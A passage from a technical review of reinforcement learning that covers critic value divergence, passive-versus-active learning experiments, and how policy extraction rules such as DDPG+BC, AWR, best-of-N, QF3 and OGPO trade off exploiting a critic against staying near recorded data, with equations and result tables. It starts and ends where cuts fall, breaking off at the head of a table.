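If $\gamma\kappa$ is below 1, $w$ shrinks towards zero. If it is above 1, every update raises the target by more than it raises the estimate, so the gap between them widens. With $\kappa = 2$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, $w$ grows by 9.8% per update and exceeds 11,000 times its starting value after 100 updates. A target network only slows this growth. If the critic fits each frozen target completely before the next refresh, $w$ still goes from 1 to 1.98 to 3.92.

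This failure depends on data being missing. If the dataset also contained a transition in which the next action ends the episode with no reward, an update on that transition would multiply $w$ by 0.6. Alternating the two updates would then shrink $w$ by about a third per pair.

Researchers call the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and training on another policy's data the deadly triad because together they can make values diverge, though they often don't. The deep Q-network (DQN), a neural-network version of Q-learning, combines all three and still learned to play many Atari games, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) notes. *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* (Achiam, Knight and Abbeel, 2019) analyses when a linear approximation of the update shrinks the largest error, which corresponds to the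 condition on $\gamma\kappa$ above.

*Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (2023) traces offline divergence to self-excitation, in which raising a value estimate also raises its own target, and predicts divergence from an eigenvalue that measures this effect. The paper proposes layer normalisation as a remedy, which rescales activations inside the network. According to *Active Advantage-Aligned Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025), this keeps values for unfamiliar actions within a limit set by the network's weights. The eigenvalue analysis doesn't extend to online training, where new transitions keep changing the data.

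### Failure on another agent's data

Fujimoto and colleagues tested whether a standard algorithm could learn from data that another agent had collected. They used DDPG, which trains a critic and a policy that maximises it, on a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forwards. In each of three experiments, one agent acted and a second agent learned only from the recordings:

- For the final-buffer experiment, the first agent trained for a million steps with strong random noise on its actions. The second agent then trained on everything the first had recorded, which gave it varied data.
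- In the concurrent experiment, both agents trained at the same time on the same data for a million steps, with a fifth as much noise. Only the first agent's actions produced new data.
- For the imitation experiment, a fully trained agent recorded a million transitions of expert behaviour, and the second agent learned from those.

The second agent performed much worse than the first in all three cases, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. The concurrent result is the most informative because both agents used the same algorithm and the same data, yet the gap appeared in every trial. With expert data, the second agent quickly switched to actions that the expert never took and failed to learn the task. The failure also occurs with discrete actions. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that existing algorithms trained on fixed Atari data performed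 worse than the policy that had collected the data, and that the best algorithms had stable value estimates.

These experiments can't separate the effect of bootstrapping from that of the critic's original errors. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) designed a more controlled version to separate them. An active agent played Atari games for 200 million steps, while a passive agent with different starting weights trained on the same batches in the same order. Both used Double DQN, which selects and values actions separately, as van Hasselt proposed. Across 57 games, the passive agent generally performed far worse than the active one. After 100 million steps, the two agents' highest-rated actions differed in more than 75% of states on average. The passive critic severely overestimated some values in about 12 of the games.

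Ostrovski and colleagues then trained the passive agent on targets computed entirely by the active agent's networks, so the passive critic no longer bootstrapped from its own estimates. Its overestimation relative to the active critic disappeared, but the performance gap between the two agents shrank only slightly, and the passive agent still failed in all but the easiest games.

In another version, Ostrovski and colleagues copied a nearly optimal trained agent, froze the original and let it keep playing, and trained the copy on the resulting data. The copy's performance collapsed quickly in most games. It collapsed just as badly when they replaced bootstrapping with plain regression on observed returns. The critic fitted the common actions well but misjudged the rare ones, and a few overrated actions were enough to ruin the policy.

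Bootstrapping therefore amplifies the problem, but it isn't necessary for collapse. In the earlier experiments, then, diverging values are a clear sign of trouble, but stable values don't show that the critic correctly ranks actions the data doesn't cover. More training on the same data doesn't help, since giving the passive agent more updates per batch made it perform worse.

### One step of improvement or many

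If the loop causes much of the damage, breaking it should help. Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained a critic to estimate only the value of the policy that recorded the data, and then improved the policy once. This critic still bootstraps, but the next actions in its targets come from the recorded behaviour, so the dataset covers them. They compared this method with two alternatives in which the critic also learns the value of the improved policy. The multi-step version fully retrains the critic and the policy in each round, while the iterative version alternates single updates of each. All three used the same penalty for moving away from the recorded behaviour.

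The tasks come from D4RL, a benchmark of fixed datasets whose scores run from about 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy, and "medium-expert" data add expert behaviour. The scores are means over ten training runs:

| Dataset | One step | Multi-step | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 55.6 | 40.8 | 47.4 |
| Walker2d, medium | 85.6 | 75.9 | 75.4 |
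| Hopper, medium | 83.3 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 93.5 | 93.6 | 93.6 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 110.9 | 76.3 | 108.2 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 102.1 | 101.3 | 82.7 |
| HalfCheetah, random | 6.9 | 13.7 | 16.3 |
| Walker2d, random | 6.1 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Hopper, random | 7.8 | 15.4 | 9.7 |

The one-step version was clearly better than the iterative version on all three medium datasets. The iterative version often began to learn and then crashed unless the penalty was strong. Goo and Niekum (2021), in *You Only Evaluate Once*, independently found that a more complicated method with a single evaluation step was competitive on part of the same benchmark.

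Brandfonbrener and colleagues attribute the failures partly to reusing the same data. Each round moves the policy towards the critic's errors. The next critic keeps those errors because it starts from the old estimates and learns from the same transitions. To test this, they trained separate critics from scratch on fresh recordings of the original behaviour. These critics also became less accurate as the policy moved away from the data, but they were not biased towards overestimation.

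More steps can still help when the data cover many actions, since repeated backups spread correct information as well as errors. This may explain the gains on two of the random datasets. But when Brandfonbrener and colleagues mixed random and medium data for HalfCheetah, a small share of medium data was enough for one step to outperform more steps.

Later algorithms showed that the number of improvement steps matters less than which actions enter the critic's targets. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) explains that implicit Q-learning makes repeated improvements but evaluates only recorded actions. In *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, Choi, Cho and Hong (2026) trained a chain of four policies, each constrained to stay close to the one before. Only the first policy supplied actions for the critic's targets. They compared the chain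 with TD3+BC, a standard algorithm that trains one policy to raise the critic's score while staying close to recorded actions.

With a small total step size, the chain and TD3+BC scored about the same over nine tasks (69.1 and 66.6). With medium step sizes, the chain averaged 79.9 and TD3+BC only 41.9. The first policy in the chain stayed closer to the recorded actions than the TD3+BC policy did, although the chain's final policy moved further away. This is consistent with a weaker feedback loop, but Choi and colleagues did not measure whether the critic was more accurate.

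Their other results show that keeping the policy out of the targets is not enough to prevent collapse. With critics from implicit Q-learning, whose targets never depend on the policy, some longer chains collapsed on expert data for Hopper and HalfCheetah, although a single step still worked well.

### Fresh data and the update-to-data ratio

Online training can undo this damage because the robot tries the actions that the critic overrates. In the three-state example, a failed attempt would lower the estimate in state 3, and later backups would lower the estimates in states 2 and 1. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that overestimation can be useful during online training because it leads the policy to explore unfamiliar actions.

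Ostrovski and colleagues found that the gap between the passive and active agents shrank substantially when 10% to 20% of each training batch came from the passive agent's own play, and disappeared at 50%. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) applies the same paired design to agents that learn a model of their environment, and also attributes the active agent's advantage to its ability to learn from its own mistakes.

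The correction has to arrive before the error grows too large. Engineers raise the update-to-data ratio (the number of training updates per environment step) to learn more from expensive robot time, but the critic then does more backups between observations. In the single-weight example, an error grows by 9.8% between observations at a ratio of 1, and about twentyfold at a ratio of 32.

Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) studied an extreme case in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*. They collected 1,000 random steps in a task where a simulated finger spins an object, then trained soft actor-critic for 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates before collecting more data. The critic's values diverged during these updates, even for state–action pairs in the data. Agents given more updates took longer to start learning afterwards, though many runs eventually recovered.

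Hussing and colleagues dispute an earlier explanation that such agents overfit their first experiences, because an overfitted critic should at least be accurate on the data it has seen, and this one wasn't. They think divergence starts when the critic overrates unseen actions and that the optimiser's momentum then amplifies it. When they forced the policy to stay close to recorded actions during the initial updates, values still diverged, but much less. Using the lower of two critics' estimates, a standard protection against overestimation, did not prevent divergence. Divergence also occurred in ordinary training. On a humanoid running task with a ratio of 32, it began at different times in different runs, and not only near the start.

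They rescaled the critic's last hidden features $\phi(s,a)$ to length 1. The critic's output is the dot product of these features and a final weight vector $w$, so its size can't exceed the length of $w$, however unusual the action. This stopped the divergence in the extreme test. Across a suite of control tasks, the rescaled critic with a ratio of 8 performed about as well on average as a standard agent with a ratio of 32 whose networks were periodically reset. Its performance dropped slightly at 32, and resetting the policy reversed much of that drop, so critic divergence was probably not the only problem.

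In a larger follow-up, *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) analysed 612 training runs at ratios from 2 to 16, using very wide critics without normalisation. They stopped a run when the critic's loss exceeded $10^8$ or its average absolute Q-value exceeded $10^6$. On the Walker2d walking task with a ratio of 4, they stopped 31 of 64 runs within 80,000 steps, although the runs differed only in their random seeds.

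Early growth in the critic's values predicted which runs would fail first. Bu and colleagues measured this growth between steps 5,000 and 15,000, when the values in the failing runs were typically less than a hundredth of the level at which those runs stopped. When two runs were compared, the one with faster growth failed first 78% of the time on Walker2d and 98% of the time on Ant, a four-legged robot. The share of inactive units in the network, which researchers often monitor as a sign of lost learning ability, predicted failure no better than chance. On HalfCheetah, critics with more than three quarters of their units inactive kept learning even at a ratio of 16, and their values stayed in the hundreds.

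A high ratio alone doesn't guarantee divergence. Bu and colleagues chose wide critics as a stress test, and the values of standard-size critics stayed bounded on Walker2d at a ratio of 16, at least for 40,000 steps. Normalisation also stabilised the wide critics. In 32 paired Walker2d runs at a ratio of 4, the stopping rule ended 17 runs with a plain critic and none with a layer-normalised one. But the normalised runs finished with a lower median return, despite their stable values.

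## Methods of policy extraction and how hard each pushes on the critic

A critic's errors affect behaviour only through policy extraction. Extraction methods differ in which actions they score and how far they let the policy move towards the highest-rated ones. If the policy also supplies the next actions in the critic's targets, these choices also affect how quickly errors spread through bootstrapping.

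### Three basic rules

The most direct rule follows the critic's action gradient. DDPG, the algorithm in Fujimoto and colleagues' experiments, trains a policy that outputs a single action $\mu_\theta(s)$ and changes its weights along

$$\nabla_\theta\, Q_\phi(s,\mu_\theta(s)) = \nabla_\theta\, \mu_\theta(s)\; \nabla_a Q_\phi(s,a)\Big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s)}$$

The last factor gives the change in each component of the action that raises the estimated value fastest. The critic scores whatever action the policy currently outputs, even if that action is not in the recorded data, and only the range of permitted actions limits how far the action can move.

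DDPG+BC adds a behaviour-cloning term with weight $\lambda$:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\,Q_\phi(s,\mu_\theta(s)) + \lambda \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\right]$$

For a Gaussian policy with a fixed standard deviation of 1, the cloning term is $-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert a-\mu_\theta(s)\rVert^2$ plus a constant. In a state with one recorded action $a$, the optimum satisfies

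$$\mu_\theta(s) - a = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\nabla_a Q_\phi(s,a')\Big|_{a'=\mu_\theta(s)}$$

The policy's distance from the recording is therefore proportional to the critic's slope. A steep slope caused by an error moves the policy further than a gentle, correct one.

Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) scores only recorded actions. The advantage $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$ compares an action with $V(s)$, an estimate of what the state is worth before the choice of action. AWR clones the data but gives more weight to actions with a high advantage:

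$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\,e^{A(s,a)/\beta}\,\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\right]$$

A smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimisation, as in the KL-penalised objective for language models. With a Gaussian policy, the mean becomes a weighted average of the recorded actions, so it can't lie outside their range.

With best-of-N, the critic scores only $N$ candidates sampled from a cloned policy. A type of action with probability $p$ under the cloned policy appears among the candidates with probability at most $Np$, so selection can make it at most $N$ times as common.

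Suppose a dataset contains three actions in one state, $-0.5$, $0$ and $0.5$, on a scale from $-1$ to $1$, and the critic's estimate for any action $a$ is $2a$. AWR moves the policy to 0.29 at $\beta = 1$ and to 0.50 at $\beta = 0.1$, and lowering $\beta$ further doesn't move it past 0.5. DDPG+BC moves it to $2/\lambda$, which is 0.25 at $\lambda = 8$, 0.5 at $\lambda = 4$ and 1.0 at $\lambda = 2$. With best-of-N, the result depends on the cloned policy. A Gaussian fitted to the three actions has a standard deviation of 0.41 and also produces actions beyond 0.5, so the best of 8 averages 0.58 and the best of 64 averages 0.96. With a flow policy that reproduced the three actions exactly, the best of 8 would be 0.5 in 96% of cases.

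If the true value is also $2a$, moving to 1.0 earns twice as much as the best recorded action. If the true value falls beyond 0.5, moving to 1.0 earns less than that action. The dataset contains no actions beyond 0.5, so it can't show which is the case.

### Extraction from flow policies

Each of a flow policy's $K$ denoising steps computes $a_{k+1} = a_k + \frac{1}{K}v_\theta(a_k, \tfrac{k}{K}, s)$. Following the critic's gradient through the whole chain requires

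$$\frac{\partial a_{k+1}}{\partial \theta} = \left(I + \frac{1}{K}\frac{\partial v_\theta}{\partial a_k}\right)\frac{\partial a_k}{\partial \theta} + \frac{1}{K}\frac{\partial v_\theta}{\partial \theta}$$

With ten steps, the effect of the weights on the first step passes through nine of the bracketed factors. If each factor multiplies that effect by 1.5, it ends up about 38 times as large, and if each halves it, it shrinks to 1/512 of its size. This growth or shrinkage explains much of the instability that Dong and colleagues describe, and it occurs even with a perfect critic.

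Several methods avoid the problem by leaving the pretrained policy frozen. *QF3* (Kim, Yi et al., 2026) describes two. DSRL trains a small policy that chooses the starting noise for the frozen flow policy. EXPO trains a second policy that edits the frozen policy's actions, and the critic selects among the edited and unedited candidates. Residual reinforcement learning similarly adds a bounded correction to the frozen policy's actions.

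In the table, $F(s,w)$ is the action that a frozen flow produces from noise $w$, $a_0$ is an action from a frozen policy, and $\rho_\psi$ and $\Delta_\psi$ are the small networks that choose the noise and the correction. The formulas for DSRL and EXPO give the general form of the objective and omit training details.

| Method | Rule | Actions that the critic scores | What limits distance from the data |
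|---|---|---|---|
| Critic gradient (DDPG) | $\max_\theta Q(s,\mu_\theta(s))$ | The policy's own action | Only the range of permitted actions |
| Critic gradient with cloning (DDPG+BC) | $\max_\theta Q(s,\mu_\theta(s)) + \lambda\log\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ | The policy's own action | The cloning weight, relative to the critic's slope |
| Weighted cloning (AWR) | $\max_\theta e^{A(s,a)/\beta}\log\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ | Recorded actions | The mean of a Gaussian policy stays within the range of recorded actions |
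| Best-of-N, frozen policy | $\arg\max_i Q(s,a_i)$ | $N$ proposals | No type of action becomes more than $N$ times as common |
| Best-of-N, retrained policy | The same, then cloning of the selected actions | Proposals of the changing policy | Up to a factor of $N$ again in each round |
| Steering the noise (DSRL) | $\max_\psi Q(s,F(s,w)),\; w\sim\rho_\psi(\cdot \mid s)$ | Outputs of the frozen flow | Only actions the flow can produce, including very rare ones |
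| Learned correction (EXPO, residual methods) | $\max_\psi Q(s,\,a_0+\Delta_\psi(s,a_0))$ | Edited proposals | The permitted size of the correction |
| Full denoising chain | $\max_\theta Q(s,a_K)$ | The policy's finished action | Nothing, unless training adds a cloning term |

Best-of-N can move much further from the data when the policy is retrained on the selected actions than when it stays frozen. If a policy learns to reproduce the best of 8 candidates and then proposes the next 8, an action that was initially very rare can become up to 64 times as common after two rounds and 512 times after three.

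### What weighted cloning leaves unused

Park and colleagues tested whether weak results in offline training come from poor critics or from poor use of them. They trained critics by three methods that the policy does not influence: implicit Q-learning, one-step evaluation of the recorded behaviour, and a contrastive method for reaching chosen goals. This let them extract several policies from the same critic, using AWR, DDPG+BC or best-of-N. They also varied the amounts of critic and policy data separately, across eight simulated environments and 15,488 training runs.

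DDPG+BC matched or beat AWR in 15 of 16 combinations of environment and critic, counting scores within 5% of the best as equal. A selection of the average scores shows how much the gap varied:

| Task and critic | AWR | DDPG+BC | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, exploratory data, implicit Q-learning | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Cheetah, exploratory data, one-step | 78 | 131 | 89 |
| Maze with varying goals, contrastive | 37 | 58 | 51 |
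| Kitchen, implicit Q-learning | 80 | 86 | 75 |
| Hopper, implicit Q-learning | 53 | 52 | 43 |
| Maze with one goal, implicit Q-learning | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Rearranging objects from images, implicit Q-learning | 23 | 20 | 14 |

The extraction rule often mattered more than the critic's training method. The gaps were largest on the exploratory datasets, which contain many different actions, mostly poor ones. These data probably let the critic judge unusual actions fairly well, and cloning gains little from imitating mostly poor actions.

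Experiments that varied the amounts of policy and critic data separately support the view that AWR leaves much of the critic's information unused. In the maze with varying goals, more policy data helped AWR, but more critic data barely did at any weighting strength. With DDPG+BC, policy data limited performance when $\lambda$ was set for strong cloning, and critic data limited it when $\lambda$ was set for weak cloning. An intermediate $\lambda$ performed well with little data of either kind.

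Park and colleagues give three possible reasons. AWR can't move beyond the recorded actions, even where the critic correctly rates a nearby action higher. AWR may also learn from only a few transitions, since one with a weight of $e^{10}$ counts as much as about 3,000 with a weight of $e^2$. In the maze experiment with the smallest dataset, strong weighting caused severe overfitting. Finally, every weight is positive, so AWR raises the probability of bad recorded actions too, though more slowly. If each state occurs once in the data, a large enough network can memorise every recorded action, and the weights then make no difference.

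Töpperwien, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rates*, measured how unevenly AWR distributes its weight. With an implicit Q-learning critic, the top 5% of transitions received between 48% and 56% of the total weight in four environments. They also calculated the effective sample size, which for weights $w_1, \dots, w_B$ is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{B\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size was between 0.13 and 0.16 of the full sample, so 1,000 transitions carried about as much information as 130 to 160 equally weighted ones. This concentration doesn't necessarily harm the policy, and it is useful if the few heavily weighted transitions are good ones. In the environment where it was greatest, a manipulation task called Scene, the same critic gave the highest success rate of the four compared, 87%. With contrastive critics in a maze, settings that concentrated the weight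 more also tended to earn higher returns.

Töpperwien and colleagues also replaced AWR with DDPG+BC without changing how the critics were trained. In a medium-sized maze, the best success rate with implicit Q-learning rose from 70% to 82%, and the average over 64 settings rose from 34% to 56%, with almost the same number of updates. With QRL, a method that learns distances between states, the best rate fell from 84% to 58%, even with about twice as many updates. The QRL critic doesn't take actions as input, so the policy gets its gradient through a separate learned model of how actions change the state. A critic can therefore give useful weights for recorded actions but a poor gradient for improving new ones.

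The comparison also depends on tuning. On a task with a single cube, DDPG+BC raised the best success rate with implicit Q-learning from 77% to 92%, but the average over all settings fell from 53% to 49%. Park and colleagues tuned the strength of extraction separately in every setting, so their results show what each rule can achieve when well tuned. They recommend always using a rule like DDPG+BC instead of AWR, but their design leaves out the feedback loop that made critics diverge in earlier experiments. Their advice is well supported for critics that learn independently of the policy, but much less so for others.

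An experiment at execution time gives further evidence that AWR leaves some of the critic's useful information unused. Park and colleagues took AWR-trained policies and moved each action a small step up the critic's gradient, $a \leftarrow a + \eta\nabla_a Q(s,a)$, without further training. This improved performance on many of the eight tasks. The step size $\eta$ ranged from 0.0003 on the kitchen task to 1 on exploratory data. Differences in the critics' value scales probably explain part of this range, but the exploratory data also cover many more actions.

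### Using the critic only to rank proposals

Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that an offline critic should not train the policy at all, because no new data will arrive to correct the critic's errors. They therefore clone a flow policy from the data, freeze it, train a critic separately, and use the critic to choose among the policy's proposals.

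Lin and colleagues tested this on 30 simulated goal-reaching tasks, five in each of six environments. The cloned policy alone succeeded in about 14% of attempts on average. A policy trained with an implicit Q-learning critic reached 47.89%, and the frozen policy with a critic of the same type reached 68.49%. Even a plain Q-learning critic, with no protection against unfamiliar actions, gave about 62%. They explain this by noting that the critic has to rank only actions similar to those in the data.

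The size of the improvement partly reflects how they set up the comparison. They chose the number of candidates separately for each task from average success over the five training runs, while the policies trained with the critic produced only one action per decision. Letting the critic choose among those policies' proposals as well removes most of the difference. In the table, both cube rows use a cloned policy, and the puzzle rows compare a cloned policy with one trained by implicit Q-learning. All figures are success rates in per cent:

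| Task, and what varies | 1 candidate | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cubes, implicit Q-learning critic | 5.3 | 69.3 | 77.1 | 69.3 | 68.8 | 62.4 |
| Two cubes, transitive critic | 5.3 | 19.5 | 26.1 | 18.7 | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| Puzzle, cloned policy | 0.0 | 32.0 | 64.4 | 75.6 | 78.2 | 76.4 |
| Puzzle, policy trained with the critic | 32.0 | 63.6 | 71.6 | 64.9 | 68.9 | 66.2 |

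On the puzzle, the policy trained with the critic did better with up to four candidates, and the cloned policy did better with eight or more. Their best results, 78.2% and 71.6%, differ by less than the typical variation between training runs. The experiment strongly supports letting the critic choose at execution time, but only weakly supports the claim that the policy should never learn from the critic.

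Letting the critic choose between two candidate actions raised success on the cube task from 5% to 69%. The critic makes this choice at every step, so a small advantage per choice probably adds up over an episode. Picking at random from 32 candidates gave 6.7%, which confirms that the critic's ranking caused the gain. Success fell with more than four candidates, as expected if larger samples more often include an action the critic overrates.

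A weak critic can also make a cloned policy worse. On three tasks with a simulated humanoid in a maze, the cloned policy succeeded in 13%, 2% and 8% of attempts, and selection by the Q-learning critic reduced all three to zero. The MolmoAct2 experiment described at the beginning used the same basic procedure, and four candidates were enough to ruin the policy. Freezing the policy prevents errors from accumulating during training, but the critic still has to rank the proposals correctly.

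Lin and colleagues also measured how far different training rules moved a policy from the cloned one. In a task where a four-legged robot moves a ball, they defined a region containing about 95% of the cloned policy's actions. After training, 16.8% of the actions of a policy trained on the critic's gradient with a cloning term fell outside this region, compared with 31.3% for a weighted-cloning method similar to AWR. Weighted cloning therefore doesn't always keep a policy closer to the cloned one. It can't easily produce actions that are absent from the data, but it can make rare recorded actions common. The measurement covers only one task and uses a two-dimensional projection of the actions, so the exact percentages mean little.

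Ranking 32 candidates took about 39 times as much computation per decision as producing one, but the delay increased only from 0.33 to 0.44 milliseconds because the hardware processed the candidates in parallel. The networks were small, and a robot policy with billions of parameters would take longer. Lin and colleagues name coverage as the main limitation, since a critic can't select a good action that the cloned policy never proposes.

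### QF3: following the gradient near recorded actions

QF3 uses the critic's gradient to train a flow policy directly, without passing it through the denoising chain. The algorithm takes a recorded action $a$ from the replay buffer, mixes it with noise as in ordinary flow training, $a_\tau = (1-\tau)z + \tau a$, and predicts the finished action in one step:

$$\hat a = a_\tau + (1-\tau)\,v_\theta(a_\tau,\tau,s)$$

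If the network outputs exactly the recorded direction $a - z$, the prediction $\hat a$ equals $a$. Generally, $\hat a$ differs from the action the full chain would produce. Near $\tau = 0$, a well-trained network predicts roughly the average recorded action, which may be a movement nobody demonstrated. Maximising the critic's score at $\hat a$ can therefore go wrong if the critic misjudges $\hat a$ or the policy never produces it.

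Kim and colleagues limit both errors by keeping the prediction close to the recorded action. They calculate the gap between the network's output and the recorded direction, $\delta = v_\theta(a_\tau,\tau,s) - (a - z)$, and clip each of its components to between $-c$ and $c$. The prediction then becomes

$$\hat a_{\text{clip}} = a + (1-\tau)\,\mathrm{clip}(\delta,-c,c)$$

so the critic never scores an action more than $(1-\tau)c$ away from the recorded one in any component. QF3 minimises

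$$-\,Q_\phi(s,\hat a_{\text{clip}}) + \lambda\,\lVert\delta\rVert^2$$

The last term is ordinary flow matching, which clones the actions in the buffer and uses the full gap. Clipping also acts as a mask on the critic's gradient:

$$\frac{\partial Q_\phi}{\partial v_i} = (1-\tau)\,m_i\,\frac{\partial Q_\phi}{\partial a_i}, \qquad m_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } |\delta_i| < c\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

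For example, if $c = 0.5$, $\tau = 0.2$ and an action's two components have gaps of 0.3 and 1.4, then without clipping the critic would score an action whose components are 0.24 and 1.12 away from the recorded ones. Clipping reduces the second distance to 0.40. The critic's gradient still adjusts the first component, but only flow matching adjusts the second until it brings the gap below 0.5, where the critic's gradient applies again.

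The clip limits only the actions that the critic scores during training, so flow matching alone keeps the policy's own actions close to the buffer. During online training, the policy's new actions enter the buffer with their real outcomes, so the permitted region moves with the policy. With a fixed dataset, the region would not move. Online, QF3 can therefore move far from its starting point in small steps, each of which is tested. It trained a simulated humanoid to walk and dance from scratch, and the policies then worked on a real robot.

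Kim and colleagues also trained without the clip. On Humanoid, a simulated walking task, training collapsed even at a learning rate of 0.00003, a tenth of the usual value, while the clipped version learned a usable policy. They also fine-tuned ABC-VLA, a pretrained policy for a two-armed robot. Without the clip, a policy that already solved the task dropped to near-zero success within the first 100,000 steps before recovering. These fine-tuning runs still included two losses that pulled the policy toward the recorded actions and the pretrained policy, but at the strengths used, these soft penalties did not prevent the drop.

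Kim and colleagues attribute the collapse to large updates from a critic that is still unreliable early in training. The later recovery fits this explanation, since failed attempts enter the buffer and correct the critic. However, the clip keeps both the one-step prediction accurate and the critic near its data, so removing it can't show which effect mattered more. At the end of training on Humanoid and Ant, the clip still blocked the critic's gradient for 15% to 18% of action components.

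The clip applies to the network's output because a fixed limit of $c$ on the action corresponds to a limit of $c/(1-\tau)$ on the output, which grows without bound near the end of denoising. Kim and colleagues found that limiting the action could perform about as well, but the learned flow bent sharply in its last steps.

### Results of QF3 in manipulation

For the manipulation tests, Kim and colleagues trained small additions to the part of ABC-VLA that produces movements and left the rest frozen. On a task of putting five bottles into a bin, success rose from 91% to 95%, and successful episodes became 22% shorter, falling from an average of 781 control steps to 606. Late in training, QF3 was 12% faster and 5 percentage points more successful than residual learning. The increase in success over the pretrained policy is less certain than the gain in speed, because each evaluation covered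 only 50 episodes in each of three training runs.

On a second task, loading plates into a rack, QF3 and residual learning performed about equally well. In a separate comparison over 50 starting conditions, QF3 raised success from 48% to 72%, largely because the fine-tuned policy passed the first plate directly from the right hand to the left in 49 of 50 episodes, while the pretrained policy did so in 4. Best-of-N or steering the noise might have found this behaviour too, since the pretrained policy already produced it.

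The limits of a frozen policy were clearer on three further tasks from the Robomimic benchmark. QF3 reached 96% success on two of them, tool hanging and a two-armed handover, while DSRL and EXPO struggled to improve on the long tasks. Kim and colleagues took the implementations and settings for DSRL and EXPO from OGPO's published code, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

Following the gradient also made QF3 sensitive to an undertrained critic. Kim and colleagues found it more sensitive than OGPO, which uses the critic's values but not its gradient. On Robomimic, they therefore trained the critic alone for 20,000 to 100,000 steps before the first policy update, and QF3 used the lowest estimate from ten critics.

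The same update works with a frozen reward model in place of a critic. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to raise its score on PickScore, a reward model for images, and the average rose from 19.72 to 22.57. They compared three ways of storing and reusing generated images, which led to similar scores but visibly different pictures. With a small buffer, the example images became more uniform and showed more close-ups, a loss of variety that the score didn't reflect. The buffer filled with the generator's own images, so the clip limited each update but not the total change.

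### Matching extraction to the critic

No extraction rule can be best for every critic. Weak extraction makes too little use of a good critic, as AWR did on the exploratory walker data, and a strong cloning term limits a policy in a similar way. When the critic is bad, strong extraction leads the policy to exploit the critic's errors, as in the MolmoAct2 experiment and in QF3 without its clip. The right strength also varies between tasks. For QF3, the clip width $c$ ranged from 0.02 to 0.5 in the manipulation experiments alone.

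The critic's own score can't be used to choose how hard to push on the critic. The highest estimate among $N$ candidates never falls as $N$ grows, and reducing $\lambda$ in DDPG+BC normally raises the policy's score. On the cube task, for example, the estimates are higher with 32 candidates than with 4, although the robot succeeds less often with 32. Choosing a setting therefore requires running the policy and counting successes. This is easier for the number of candidates, which can change between one attempt and the next, than for the cloning weight or clip width, where each new value requires another training run.

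## Success rate against speed in robot fine-tuning

The reward in many robot tasks also penalises slow work, so the success rate alone doesn't always show whether a policy is exploiting its critic. If success falls while the robot gets faster, the policy may be exploiting the critic's errors, or it may have found a quicker and riskier method that the reward favours. Patil and colleagues developed OGPO (off-policy generative policy optimisation) to fine-tune flow and diffusion policies. On two simulated manipulation tasks, successful episodes soon became shorter under the basic version of OGPO, but the success rate stalled on one task and fluctuated on the other. Critic exploitation and a riskier method are both plausible explanations for these results.

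### How OGPO trains a policy

OGPO starts from a cloned policy and adjusts all of its weights. It trains ten critics on a replay buffer with the usual temporal-difference loss. To improve the policy, it treats the denoising of a single action as a short decision problem rather than following the critics' gradient. Each denoising step is one decision, and only the finished action earns a reward, which is its estimated Q-value. The robot doesn't move during denoising, so the algorithm can try many actions in one recorded state.

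For each state, the policy generates $N = 32$ candidate actions. The advantage of candidate $j$ is its score minus the group's average:

$$\hat A_j = Q_{\text{targ}}(s,a^{(j)}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Q_{\text{targ}}(s,a^{(i)})$$

OGPO then applies proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that makes actions with positive advantages more likely and actions with negative advantages less likely, in small steps. PPO needs a probability for each denoising step, but an ordinary flow step is deterministic. OGPO therefore adds a little Gaussian noise to every step, along with a correction that is meant to keep the overall distribution of actions the same. The following ratio compares the probability of a whole denoising chain under the trained policy with its probability under a reference policy:

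$$\omega = \prod_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\pi_\theta(a_{k+1} \mid a_k, s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_{k+1} \mid a_k, s)}$$

PPO maximises

$$\min\big(\omega \hat A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\omega,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A\big)$$

These experiments use $\varepsilon = 0.01$, so once a good chain is 1% more likely than under the reference policy, making it more likely brings no further gain.

The clip limits each update but not the total change, because the reference policy is a copy that moves 5% of the way towards the trained policy at every update. If probabilities changed in proportion to the weights, a chain's probability could grow by about 0.05% per update, or 2.7-fold every 2,000 updates. In the study's main experiments, each run makes at least two million updates, one per step.

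OGPO needs far less robot data than DPPO, an earlier method that treats the denoising steps and the robot's movements as one long sequence. On two tasks, DPPO took about ten times as long to match the final success rate of OGPO+, an improved version described below. OGPO can still exploit the critic, because an action the critic overrates receives a high advantage whether or not the algorithm uses a gradient.

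### Shorter episodes without more successes

The main experiments use three tasks from the Robomimic benchmark. The simulated robot receives a reward of −1 for every step until it succeeds.

| Task | What the robot has to do | Time limit in steps | Discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
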